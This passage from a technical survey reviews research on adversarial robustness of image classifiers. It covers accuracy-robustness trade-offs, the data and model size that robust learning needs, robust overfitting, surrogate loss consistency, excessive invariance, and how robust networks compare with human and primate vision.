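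Let p be 0.95, d be 10,000 and η be 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by −0.06y. The average then has a mean of −0.03y, and its sign is almost always wrong. The same attacker can hardly affect the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature has a clean accuracy and a robust accuracy of 95%.

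Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the budget is at least 2η, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

δp / (1 − p)

This happens because the attack makes inputs from one class look like inputs from the other. For example, a positive input may have a correct strong feature. After the attack, its weak features look negative, so it is indistinguishable from a clean negative input whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier can't give these two inputs different labels, so it gets one of them wrong.

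Inputs with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the clean data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy errs on only 1% of the data, so it can misclassify at most a fifth of these inputs. It therefore correctly classifies at most a fifth of the attacked inputs whose strong feature is correct. Those make up 95% of the data, so its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.20, or 19%. This limit rises to 76% at 96% clean accuracy and to 95% at 95% clean accuracy.

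More data would not help, because even someone who knew the distribution exactly would have to use the weak features to get above 95% accuracy. In real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when the training set was small, especially on MNIST, but reduced it with the full training sets.

### How far apart are real images?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied that image datasets don't resemble this task. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. If two images are more than 2ε apart, the ℓ∞ balls of radius ε around them don't overlap, and a classifier can give each ball its own label.

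| Dataset | 2ε at the usual budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

These figures leave out a few duplicate images with conflicting labels and a few very noisy ones.

Yang and colleagues then proved that a classifier can be both robust and accurate if the classes are separated. Their classifier measures the distance from its input to each class and picks the nearest. If any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, an image that moves by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the prediction stays correct. The classifier is also smooth, because the distance to a class changes by at most as much as the image does.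 For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual budget.

The proof doesn't apply to the task of Tsipras and colleagues, where the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the noise can put an input from either class anywhere. Both sides' mathematics is correct, so they disagree about which premise fits real photographs. Tsipras and colleagues assume that the most accurate predictions depend on features an attacker can reverse, while Yang and colleagues assume that the classes are as well separated in general as they are in the datasets.

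Distances within a dataset are weak evidence for that second premise. If we drew 50,000 inputs from the task above, with 10,000 noisy features, the closest two inputs with different labels would typically be about 4 apart, far more than the 2ε of 0.12. The sample would easily pass the separation test, although no classifier can be both 99% accurate and robust on the task. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. Building their classifier also requires knowing every image that each class could contain, which no training set provides.

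In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) attribute the apparent conflict between accuracy and robustness to the usual definition of robustness, which requires the original label even when the perturbation changes the correct answer. They instead count a perturbation as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as human vision, gives the same label before and after it. If the reference is the most accurate classifier possible, it is also the most robust under this definition, so the trade-off disappears. In the task above, shifting the weak features changes the most probable label, so the shift would no longer count as adversarial.

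Under the usual definition, Suggala and colleagues must also assume that the most accurate classifier never changes its answer within ε of an input. This is close to the separation that Yang and colleagues assume. The trade-off can also return under the new definition if the reference isn't the most accurate classifier. If people are the reference, for instance, they might ignore weak features that help to predict the labels. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that some image classifiers beat people on benchmarks partly by using such features.

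### How large the accuracy cost is now

On CIFAR-10, better training has greatly reduced the loss of clean accuracy. The network that held the robustness record in 2024 is only about one point less accurate on clean images than the ordinarily trained network on the same leaderboard. The comparison favors the robust network, which was trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images. In Carmon and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary network trained with extra images reached 96.4%. Still, most of the 8-point loss in 2017 was evidently avoidable.

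Some of the remaining accuracy loss may not improve robustness. *Robust Alignment* tested this with a small CIFAR-10 network by separating "boundary" images, which the network classifies correctly but can misclassify after a perturbation of just 0.8/255. Weakening the training attack on these images to 0.8/255, or removing it, hardly changed the network's robustness, and a suitably weak attack improved its clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images greatly reduced robustness. The paper proposes that full-strength attacks on boundary images only make the decision boundary more complicated. These results suggest that standard adversarial training has not reached the point where higher accuracy requires lower robustness, though they don't rule out such a trade-off at higher accuracies.

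### Why robust learning needs more examples

Yang and colleagues blame much of the loss of accuracy on poor generalisation, where what a network learns from training images doesn't carry over to new ones. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified about 93% of attacked training images but only 43.5% of attacked test images. They tried dropout, a standard remedy that randomly switches off units during training. It raised the robust accuracy of TRADES with β = 6 from 48.58% to 52.32% under ten-step PGD, without reducing clean accuracy. It made almost no difference to ordinary adversarial training.

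A shortage of data could also explain the gap. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied the two-cloud model that Carmon and colleagues later used to analyse pseudo-labels. The clouds are Gaussian and centred on θ and −θ, where θ has length √d.

Suppose each input has 10,000 numbers, each entry of θ is 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A learner can multiply a single training example by its label and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. The score on a new input averages about 10,000 in the correct direction, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so one example is enough for more than 99.9% clean accuracy.

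With ε = 0.25, an attacker can reduce the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or about 10,200. This is slightly more than the average score, so robust accuracy is just under 50%. Most of the sum comes from noise in the weights. Averaging three examples removes some of this noise and cuts the attacker's effect to about 6,100, which raises robust accuracy to about 99%.

Three examples is not many, but the number grows with dimension. Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow in proportion to d^(1/4), which keeps one example sufficient for clean accuracy. For budgets above a small threshold, the number sufficient for robust accuracy is then proportional to

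ε²√d

With a hundred times as many input numbers, the learner would need about ten times as many examples. No algorithm can do much better, whether it trains a linear classifier or a neural network. If the number of examples is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, robust error stays close to 50%.

The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends heavily on the kind of data. In a second model, every input number is +1 or −1 and matches its class pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But first rounding every input number to +1 or −1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network relied on similar thresholds. When Schmidt and colleagues built a threshold into an MNIST network, it needed far fewer examples to become robust.

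Learning a robust classifier still requires enough data when the classes are separated. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) illustrates this with two groups of points in a plane. Many lines separate the groups with perfect accuracy. If the required robustness radius is as large as the gap allows, only one of these lines is robust, and the learner can find it only from examples near the edges of the groups. So even if a robust classifier exists, as Yang and colleagues argue, the training set may be too small to identify it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly argues that the difficulty for neural networks is learning robust classifiers that generalise well.

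### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks can usually train until they fit every example without losing test accuracy, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks often cannot. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaked shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and then fell, while the loss on attacked training images kept decreasing. They called this robust overfitting. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it is gradual and also affects training with strong attacks.

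| Dataset | Norm and budget | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. With early stopping, ordinary adversarial training reached 56.8% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with the 56.6% Zhang and colleagues reported for TRADES. Robust accuracy also fell in Rice and colleagues' TRADES run, from a peak of 55.9% to 49.4% at the end. Much of TRADES's apparent advantage over earlier results therefore came from stopping training at a good time. Rice and colleagues used the test images to choose the stopping point, so their best figures are slightly too high.

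They also tried penalties on the weights, two ways of altering the training images, smoother learning-rate schedules and larger networks. None did better than early stopping. Adding unlabelled images could do better, but the results then varied widely from one pass through the data to the next.

One explanation is that the network memorises its hardest examples. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* that an attack increases the difficulty of hard examples more than that of easy ones. Suppose an attack lowers the correct class's score by 1 in a two-class model. The loss rises from 0.007 to 0.018 if the score was 5, but from 0.31 to 0.69 if it was 1.

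Lee and colleagues tracked the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 training images. After the learning rate fell, the network began to fit attacked versions of the hard images, and robust accuracy on test images dropped quickly. The network's accuracy on the easy images barely changed. Removing hard images improved robust test accuracy in adversarial training more than it improved clean accuracy in ordinary training. Choosing how many to remove is difficult, so they propose keeping them all but giving harder images softer labels, which assign some probability to other classes.

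Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, found a similar pattern in a simpler model that approximates very wide networks. In the cases they analysed, adversarial training without regularisation gave a larger test error and a larger Lipschitz constant than ordinary training. With a suitable penalty on the size of the fitted function, both were smaller than with ordinary training. Their analysis covers only very small perturbations. Early stopping also limits how closely a network fits its training data, which may be why it helps.

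### When minimising robust training error fails

Adversarial training relies on the assumption that a classifier with low robust error on the training set will also have low robust error on new inputs. In ordinary learning, a classical result supports the corresponding assumption. It concerns the VC dimension of a set of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way. If this number is finite, then with enough examples, any classifier in the set with the lowest training error will do nearly as well on new data as the best one in the set.

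Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that the robust version of this result is false. We can illustrate their construction with 30 points whose norm balls don't overlap. The correct label is always positive. Every classifier in the set labels all 30 points correctly but mislabels one location in each of exactly 10 balls. No two classifiers mislabel the same location. The set's VC dimension is at most 1, so ordinary learning is easy.

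Now suppose real inputs come from only 20 of the 30 points, and the learner isn't told which. One classifier has all its weak spots in the balls around the other 10 points, so its robust error is zero. After seeing 10 different real inputs, the learner can rule out classifiers with weak spots in those 10 balls. Many classifiers remain, with weak spots spread over the 20 unseen balls, and half of those balls surround real inputs. If the learner picks any one of them, on average about 5 of the 20 real inputs will have weak spots in their balls, which is a robust error of 25%.

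With more points, larger training sets also fail. Montasser and colleagues combined infinitely many such cases into a single set of classifiers, still with VC dimension at most 1, for which no fixed number of training examples is always enough. This holds for every proper learner (one that must return a classifier from the set), including one that minimises robust training error.

An improper learner may return a classifier outside the set. In the 30-point example, it could return the majority vote of three classifiers from the set. At most one of them is wrong at any location, so the majority is always right. Montasser and colleagues proved that some improper method works for every set with a finite VC dimension, though it may need exponentially many examples.

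This is a worst case over all possible data, and nobody has shown that image classifiers resemble it. Proper learning can succeed when the inputs follow a known distribution. *Geometrically Constrained Learning II* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) gives a method for learning smooth functions of Gaussian inputs. The method fits a polynomial while limiting the average amount by which its slope exceeds a chosen Lipschitz bound, then repairs the steep regions that remain. The resulting function satisfies the bound everywhere, not just near the training examples. For a fixed accuracy and Lipschitz bound, the running time is polynomial in the number of input dimensions, but the exponent grows as the required error shrinks. The method predicts numbers rather than classes, and a companion paper covers robust classification.

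### Loss functions that reward indecision

Even with unlimited data, training minimises a smooth loss instead of the error rate. In a two-class problem, the loss is φ(yf(x)), where f(x) is the classifier's score. Researchers call such a loss consistent if driving its average to the lowest possible value does the same to the error rate. The logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, is consistent for ordinary error.

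No convex loss is consistent for robust error on every distribution. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) explains this with the example of an input that is equally likely to have either label. Any convex loss on that input is lowest on average at a score of zero, but changing the input within the ball can easily flip the sign of a score close to zero.

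If the score is 0.001 throughout the ball, the classifier always predicts "positive" and is wrong half the time, which is the lowest error possible. If the score instead alternates between 0.001 and −0.001 within the ball, an attacker can find an input whose score has the wrong sign, whatever the true label is, so robust error is 100%. The worst-case logistic loss is then only 0.6936, while the lowest possible average is 0.6931. Shrinking the scores further brings the loss as close to the minimum as we like, but robust error stays at 100%.

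The remedy is a loss that penalises indecision. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) proved that a loss is consistent for robust error exactly when, for an input with evenly split labels, some scores give a lower average loss than zero does. Shifting a sigmoid achieves this. With

φ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(t − 1))

a score of zero has a loss of 0.73, while a very large positive or negative score has an average loss of 0.5. This function isn't convex, however, and convex losses are usually easier to minimise.

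Such results are easy to get wrong. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) had already ruled out convex losses for linear classifiers and proposed non-convex ones, testing each loss on one input at a time. That test is enough to establish consistency in ordinary classification, but *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) showed that it is not enough for robust error, because the worst-case loss at one input also depends on the classifier's scores at nearby inputs.

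The failure of convex losses to be consistent may matter little in practice. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, proved that, under reasonable assumptions about the data, a convex loss is consistent exactly when the best robust classifier is essentially unique. To define "essentially", *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) counts two best classifiers as the same if relabelling any of the inputs on which they disagree still gives a best classifier. Most benchmark images have a clear label, so evenly split labels are probably not the main reason adversarial training falls short.

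### The law of robustness

The last cost is model size. A network with about as many parameters as training examples can usually fit all their labels. In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke proved that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes far more. For n examples with d input dimensions and a network with p parameters, their bound on the Lipschitz constant L is, ignoring constants and logarithms,

L ≥ √(nd/p)

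The bound applies when the network fits the training labels more closely than the noise in them should allow, and when the inputs are spread out in a particular way, as points on a high-dimensional sphere are. On such data, a smooth function is close to its average value almost everywhere. The chance that one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L matches the noise in n labels is roughly exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions. For at least one of them to match, p has to be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound.

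CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 154 million. Ignoring constants, L is at least 55 for a network with 50,000 parameters and at least 10 for one with 1.5 million. The bound falls to 1 only when the network has about 154 million parameters. Many image classifiers are smaller, though the largest in Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling study had 316 million.

The right value of d may be much lower. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) notes that if the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, d can be the dimension of that surface. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that natural photographs of one class lie on a surface of about 20 dimensions. With d = 20, the threshold would be only a million parameters, and most image networks would already exceed it.

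Von Berg and colleagues also extended the law to classifiers. They measure a classifier's robustness by the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, because the Lipschitz constant of the logits depends on the logits' scale. In high dimensions, if a classifier fits noisy labels too closely, this distance is at most proportional to √(p/(nd)). Such a classifier must therefore be unstable when p ≈ n, and it needs p ≈ nd for the average distance to be large. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks were more stable and also more accurate on test images. This is consistent with the law but doesn't establish that the networks' size caused the stability.

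The law gives only a minimum size, so a large network can still be fragile unless training finds a smooth fit among the many possible ones. The bound also doesn't apply to a network that hasn't fitted the noise, which early stopping helps prevent.

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robustness on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, address this for squared error. If the labels contain noise with variance σ², no predictor can have a test loss below σ². Suppose σ² is 0.25 and a network with L = 1 fits its training labels perfectly. A perturbation of length 0.1 can change its output by at most 0.1, so its robust training loss is at most 0.01, but its robust test loss is at least 0.25. A network can therefore be large enough to satisfy the law and smooth enough to look robust on its training data, yet do much worse on new inputs.

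They also consider a version of the law without the assumption about how the inputs are spread. Its bound on L grows only as n^(1/d), which is about 1.004 for CIFAR-10, compared with 1 for a single example. Without some assumption about the data, the number of training images barely limits how smooth an image classifier can be.

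## Invariance to changes that matter

A network trained to ignore every change in a norm ball will also ignore any that alter the right answer. This excessive invariance is more serious when the norm matches human judgement less closely.

### Errors of sensitivity and errors of invariance

The usual adversarial example exposes an error of sensitivity, in which the model's prediction changes although people give the changed input the same label as the original. In an error of invariance, the model keeps its prediction although people give the changed input a different label.

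Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found errors of invariance in networks with no robust training. They built an image classifier that can run backwards, because its 1,000 ImageNet logits and a long list of other outputs together determine the input exactly. They combined the logits from one image with the other outputs from a second image and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. A gradient search had nearly the same effect on an ordinary ResNet-152. They trace the problem to the cross-entropy loss, which can be small even when a network ignores some features that matter to people.

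The same mistake can count as either kind of error, depending on where the attacker starts. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann et al., 2019) illustrates this with a classifier that predicts whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or 1.3. The classifier measures the point's distance from the centre but ignores a few of the coordinates. Suppose its threshold is 1.15, and a point's measured coordinates have length 1 while its ignored coordinates have length 0.83. The true distance is √(1² + 0.83²), or about 1.3, so the point is on the outer sphere, but the classifier places it on the inner one. An attacker who starts on the inner sphere can reach this point by adding 0.83 in the ignored coordinates, which leaves the prediction unchanged even though the correct label is now different. An attacker can also reach it by moving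 along the outer sphere from a correctly classified point, in which case the prediction changes when it should have stayed the same.

To study such errors inside norm balls, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, added a size limit. Write f(x) for the model's prediction and o(x) for the label people give. If f(x) is correct, then x* is an invariance-based adversarial example when

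f(x*) = f(x), o(x*) ≠ o(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

Without the limit, an attack on the final prediction would be trivial, because the attacker could replace a picture of an 8 with one of another digit that the model already mistakes for an 8.

### Why no budget suits every change

A distance is aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all the images in its own class than to any image in another class. The ℓp norms are not aligned with human labels for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the bird in an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19. Random noise with the same norm was imperceptible.

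If a model is robust on this photograph up to a budget of 15, the harmless noise of length 19 may still change its prediction. If the model is robust up to 25, it must classify the pineapple as a goldfinch. More generally, let ε*(x) be the length of the shortest change that gives x a different class. If the norm is misaligned at x, some harmless change is longer than ε*(x), so any budget large enough to cover that harmless change also covers one that changes the class.

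A model trained with a small budget may still handle larger harmless changes correctly, but a model whose prediction stays the same throughout too large a ball must misclassify some input in it.

An aligned distance would avoid this dilemma, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing one is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Given an aligned distance, we could store one labelled image from each class and give every new image the label of the nearest stored one, which would always be from the right class by the definition of alignment. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we could define an aligned distance as 0 between images of the same class and 1 between images of different classes.

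The proof concerns perfect alignment over all images. An imperfect distance could still follow human judgement better than an ℓp norm does.

### A certified model that disagrees with people

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, the only image dataset on which models were robust to large perturbations. For each of 100 test digits, they rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training digits from other classes to find one that closely matched it. They then made the test digit as similar to the match as the limit on perturbation size allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand under the same kind of limit. Forty people labelled a mixture of changed and unchanged digits.

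| Type of change | Digits that at least 70% of people gave the same new label |
|---|---|
| Automatic, about 25 pixels | 55% |
| Automatic, ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | 26% |
| Automatic, ℓ∞ budget 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, ℓ∞ budget 0.4 | 88% |

They then tested a model with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples at that budget, its predictions matched 96% of the original labels but only 63% of people's new judgements (the paper's introduction gives 60%). It agreed with people on 12% of the 50 hand-made examples.

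A model that never changed its answer would get almost exactly these scores, since people changed theirs on 37% and 88% of the images. The model did what its certificate guaranteed. If the hand-edited digits are typical, at least 75% of test digits (88% plus 87%, minus 100%) have both a certificate and a nearby image that people label differently, and the model is provably wrong on that nearby image.

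A budget of 0.4 is extreme, because at 0.5 an attacker could turn every picture into the same uniform grey. But disagreement with people also appeared at 0.3, the standard MNIST budget. The next table covers only images that people had relabelled. Binary-ABS is a defence that turns every pixel black or white before classifying the digit.

| Model | Agrees with people, about 25 pixels | Agrees, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Agrees, ℓ∞ 0.4 |
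|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The ordinary network also disagreed with people on many of these digits, so robust training doesn't account for all the errors, but every robust model did worse. The samples are small, especially at 0.3, where few of the changes altered people's labels.

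Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less often the networks' labels matched those people gave.

### Why accuracy does not reveal the problem

The certified model did well on ordinary test images despite ignoring meaningful changes, because MNIST contains few images that would expose the fault. Its digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white, so pictures halfway between two digits rarely appear in the training or test set.

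This weakens the argument based on the distances Yang and colleagues measured between images. Balls of radius 0.3 around MNIST training digits with different labels do not overlap, yet people gave a different label to about a quarter of the digits that were edited by hand within that radius. The label people give an image can therefore change within the gap between the dataset's classes.

Tramèr and colleagues describe a simple task in which a benchmark favours excessive invariance. One feature is ½ or −½, and its sign always gives the true label. Another is 1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label in general, but it matches the label 99% of the time in the dataset because the people who assembled the dataset left out unusual cases.

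An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.99 cannot flip the second feature's sign, so a classifier that uses only this feature has about 99% robust accuracy on the benchmark. But the attacker can flip the first feature's sign, which changes the true label, and so can make the classifier wrong every time. MNIST has features like the second one. The number of bright pixels is generally a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is fairly predictive and hard to change with a budget of 0.4.

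### Smaller budgets, data augmentation and other distances

The simplest reply is to use smaller perturbation budgets. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues' human study found that attacks made 7.3% of test images invalid, far fewer than on MNIST at 0.4. Some defences have aimed for 32/255, although Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled people. They also cite a 16/255 attack that made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and ImageNet has classes for both cats and shower curtains.

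Smaller budgets reduce the problem but may not remove it. On images changed by 0.3 or more, even MNIST networks trained with budgets below 0.1 matched human labels less often than an ordinary network did. Training had made them less responsive to meaningful changes well beyond their training budgets.

Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, can fill some of the gaps between classes. In another MNIST experiment, Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attacker who slightly rotated and shifted each digit before adding a bounded perturbation. These networks agreed with people more often on the invariance examples. High robust accuracy also became harder to reach as the perturbation budget grew, so excessive invariance began to lower a network's score on the benchmark. But networks trained with large budgets still did worse than an ordinary one.

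A third option is to replace the norm with a perceptual distance, perhaps one computed from a network's activations. The pineapple might then count as a bigger change than the noise. However, the distance would inherit the invariances of the network used to compute it. In 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues constructed pairs of images that look completely different but have identical logits, so a distance based on those logits would be zero for each pair.

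Jacobsen and colleagues changed the loss instead. In their reversible network, a second classifier tries to predict the label from the outputs other than the logits, and training makes those outputs useless for this purpose. This forces information about the label into the logits. They proved that the logits keep this information under certain kinds of change in the data, assuming the change doesn't make the other outputs more informative about the label. The method needs a network that can run backwards.

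### Harmless changes outside the ball

Norm balls also leave out many changes that a classifier should ignore, and robustness in one norm guarantees little in another. Robustness within an ℓ2 radius guarantees robustness only to a much smaller ℓ∞ budget, as the conversion of certified radii showed. Conversely, robustness to an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.03, because an attacker could exceed the budget by putting any larger ℓ2 change into one colour value.

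Networks can do better than these guarantees but often don't. This table gives Tramèr and colleagues' MNIST results when the original label counts as correct.

| Model | Up to 25 pixels changed | ℓ∞ 0.3 | ℓ∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 0% | 92% | 7% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 2 | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 77% | 60% |

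Robustness to ℓ∞ changes gave no protection when the attacker could change a few pixels completely. It also nearly disappeared when the ℓ∞ budget rose from 0.3 to 0.4. Training against ℓ1 perturbations, whose total size is limited, transferred better to changes in a few pixels, with robust accuracy between 41% and 65%. Binary-ABS had the broadest robustness in the table, with 60% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, but it agreed with people on only 8% of the images that people labelled differently after the change.

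Small rotations usually fall outside norm balls, so an attacker has to apply them separately, as Tramèr and colleagues did in training. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, cite evidence that models with more tolerance of Gaussian noise also tend to be more robust to other corruptions, such as blur, and to attacks. But Tramèr and colleagues cite three studies in which gaining robustness to ℓp perturbations made networks less robust to other small changes, so a network needs separate tests for the changes it will face.

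### How many images a network calls a cat

Excessive invariance also occurs far from any real photograph. An ordinary network confidently labels vast numbers of noise images as cats, although people see no cat in them. Salvatore and colleagues measured how widely these images are spread.

For each class, they considered the set of all images that a network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample this set, they started with random pixels and repeatedly changed them in the direction that most increased the class's probability, stopping once it passed 0.9. They then estimated how many dimensions the samples occupied.

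One of their measures, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along the principal directions:

(Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

If the samples vary equally in two directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 2. If the variances in those two directions are 9 and 1, the ratio is 1.2, because one direction dominates. The other measure estimates dimension from each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. It needs a very large number of samples in high dimensions, so for networks it gives only a lower bound.

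| CIFAR-10 images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs of one class | About 10 | About 20 |
| One class, ordinary network | About 3,060 | At least 500 |
| One class, most robust networks | About 250 | At least 150 |

The paper's headline comparison, between 3,060 dimensions and 20, mixes the two measures, but the gap is very large on either one. The result for CLIP was especially odd because the set of images that closely matched a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as the set that matched "a photo of a bedroom".

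Higher robust accuracy was linked to fewer dimensions across the 18 CIFAR-10 networks, and the same link appeared on ImageNet. Robust training can therefore make a network more invariant near real images and less likely to classify noise confidently.

To support their view that high dimension causes adversarial examples, Salvatore and colleagues calculated distances to a d-dimensional ellipsoid in D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid includes the term (D − d)/6, so it shrinks as d grows. In their example, it fell from about 500 to about 50.

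That is still too far for the usual attack, because an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows a perturbation with a squared ℓ2 length of at most about 3. The calculation shows why extra dimensions bring the set closer, but it doesn't show that the set gets close enough to explain adversarial examples.

The measurements on real networks don't settle the question either. Nobody lowered the dimension while holding the rest of the training fixed, so adversarial training could have caused both the lower dimension and the higher robustness. There are three other reasons for caution:

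- **Confidence affects the measurement.** Robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a probability of 60% to 70%, compared with 95% or more for ordinary networks. The threshold of 0.9 is therefore much stricter for robust networks. Dividing all the logits by a constant above 1 would shrink the set without changing a single prediction.
- **Distance and dimension aren't independent measurements.** If the search reaches the set after a tiny change, the samples are still almost random noise, which varies in every direction. A short distance therefore produces a high participation ratio.
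- **A related study found the opposite trend.** Fort and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2026 paper, searched random slices of image space for images that a network assigned to a chosen class. The fewer dimensions a slice needed, the higher their estimate of the set's dimension. Networks with higher-dimensional sets were more robust to noise and other corruptions.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because the 2022 paper used a different measure, mostly compared conventionally trained networks and didn't test adversarial attacks. But together they show that reducing dimension doesn't always go with greater robustness. A better test would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional sets, without showing them adversarial images, and then attack them.

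### Do robust networks resemble human vision?

If robust networks responded to images as people do, their answers would change when people's did. Some evidence from primate brains suggests a resemblance. For *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. Over six days, they fitted a network to the recordings and used it to design small image changes that would alter each site's response.

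Relative to their normal range of responses, units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the brain sites, while units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive. The brain may be more sensitive than measured, because the attacks relied on an imperfect model of it.

In *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) argued that fragile neurons don't imply fragile perception. The brain may spread information about an object over many neurons, so that changing one neuron has little effect on what the animal perceives.

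Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used networks to design changes to ImageNet photographs. They then showed people each altered photograph for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine animal categories it belonged to. The changes had an ℓ2 length of up to 30, or about 20 levels out of 255 per colour value on average.

Changes designed on an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. The largest changes designed on a robust network made about 90% of answers differ from the original category. When the changes targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes still had to be about twice as large to mislead people as often as they misled the robust networks.

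These results also limit how much robustness we should want. A network whose output stayed the same after every change of length 30 would label many of these pictures differently than people do.

The results of other comparisons between networks and brains depend on what researchers measure. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* reports that an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 predicted monkey neurons' responses to natural images almost equally well, but images designed with the robust network controlled the neurons' firing much more precisely. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) compared 118 models on 106 benchmarks and found only a weak correlation between average similarity to biological vision and accuracy under AutoAttack, though some benchmarks of sensitivity to texture or shape strongly predicted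 robustness.

Training networks to match human brain activity may also make them more robust. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) describes networks trained to do this as well as to classify images. They were more robust than networks trained to match random signals or brain responses to the wrong images, and matching later visual areas increased robustness more.

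The strongest evidence against a close match comes from images designed to make robust networks disagree. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took every pair among four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that one network confidently called, say, a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

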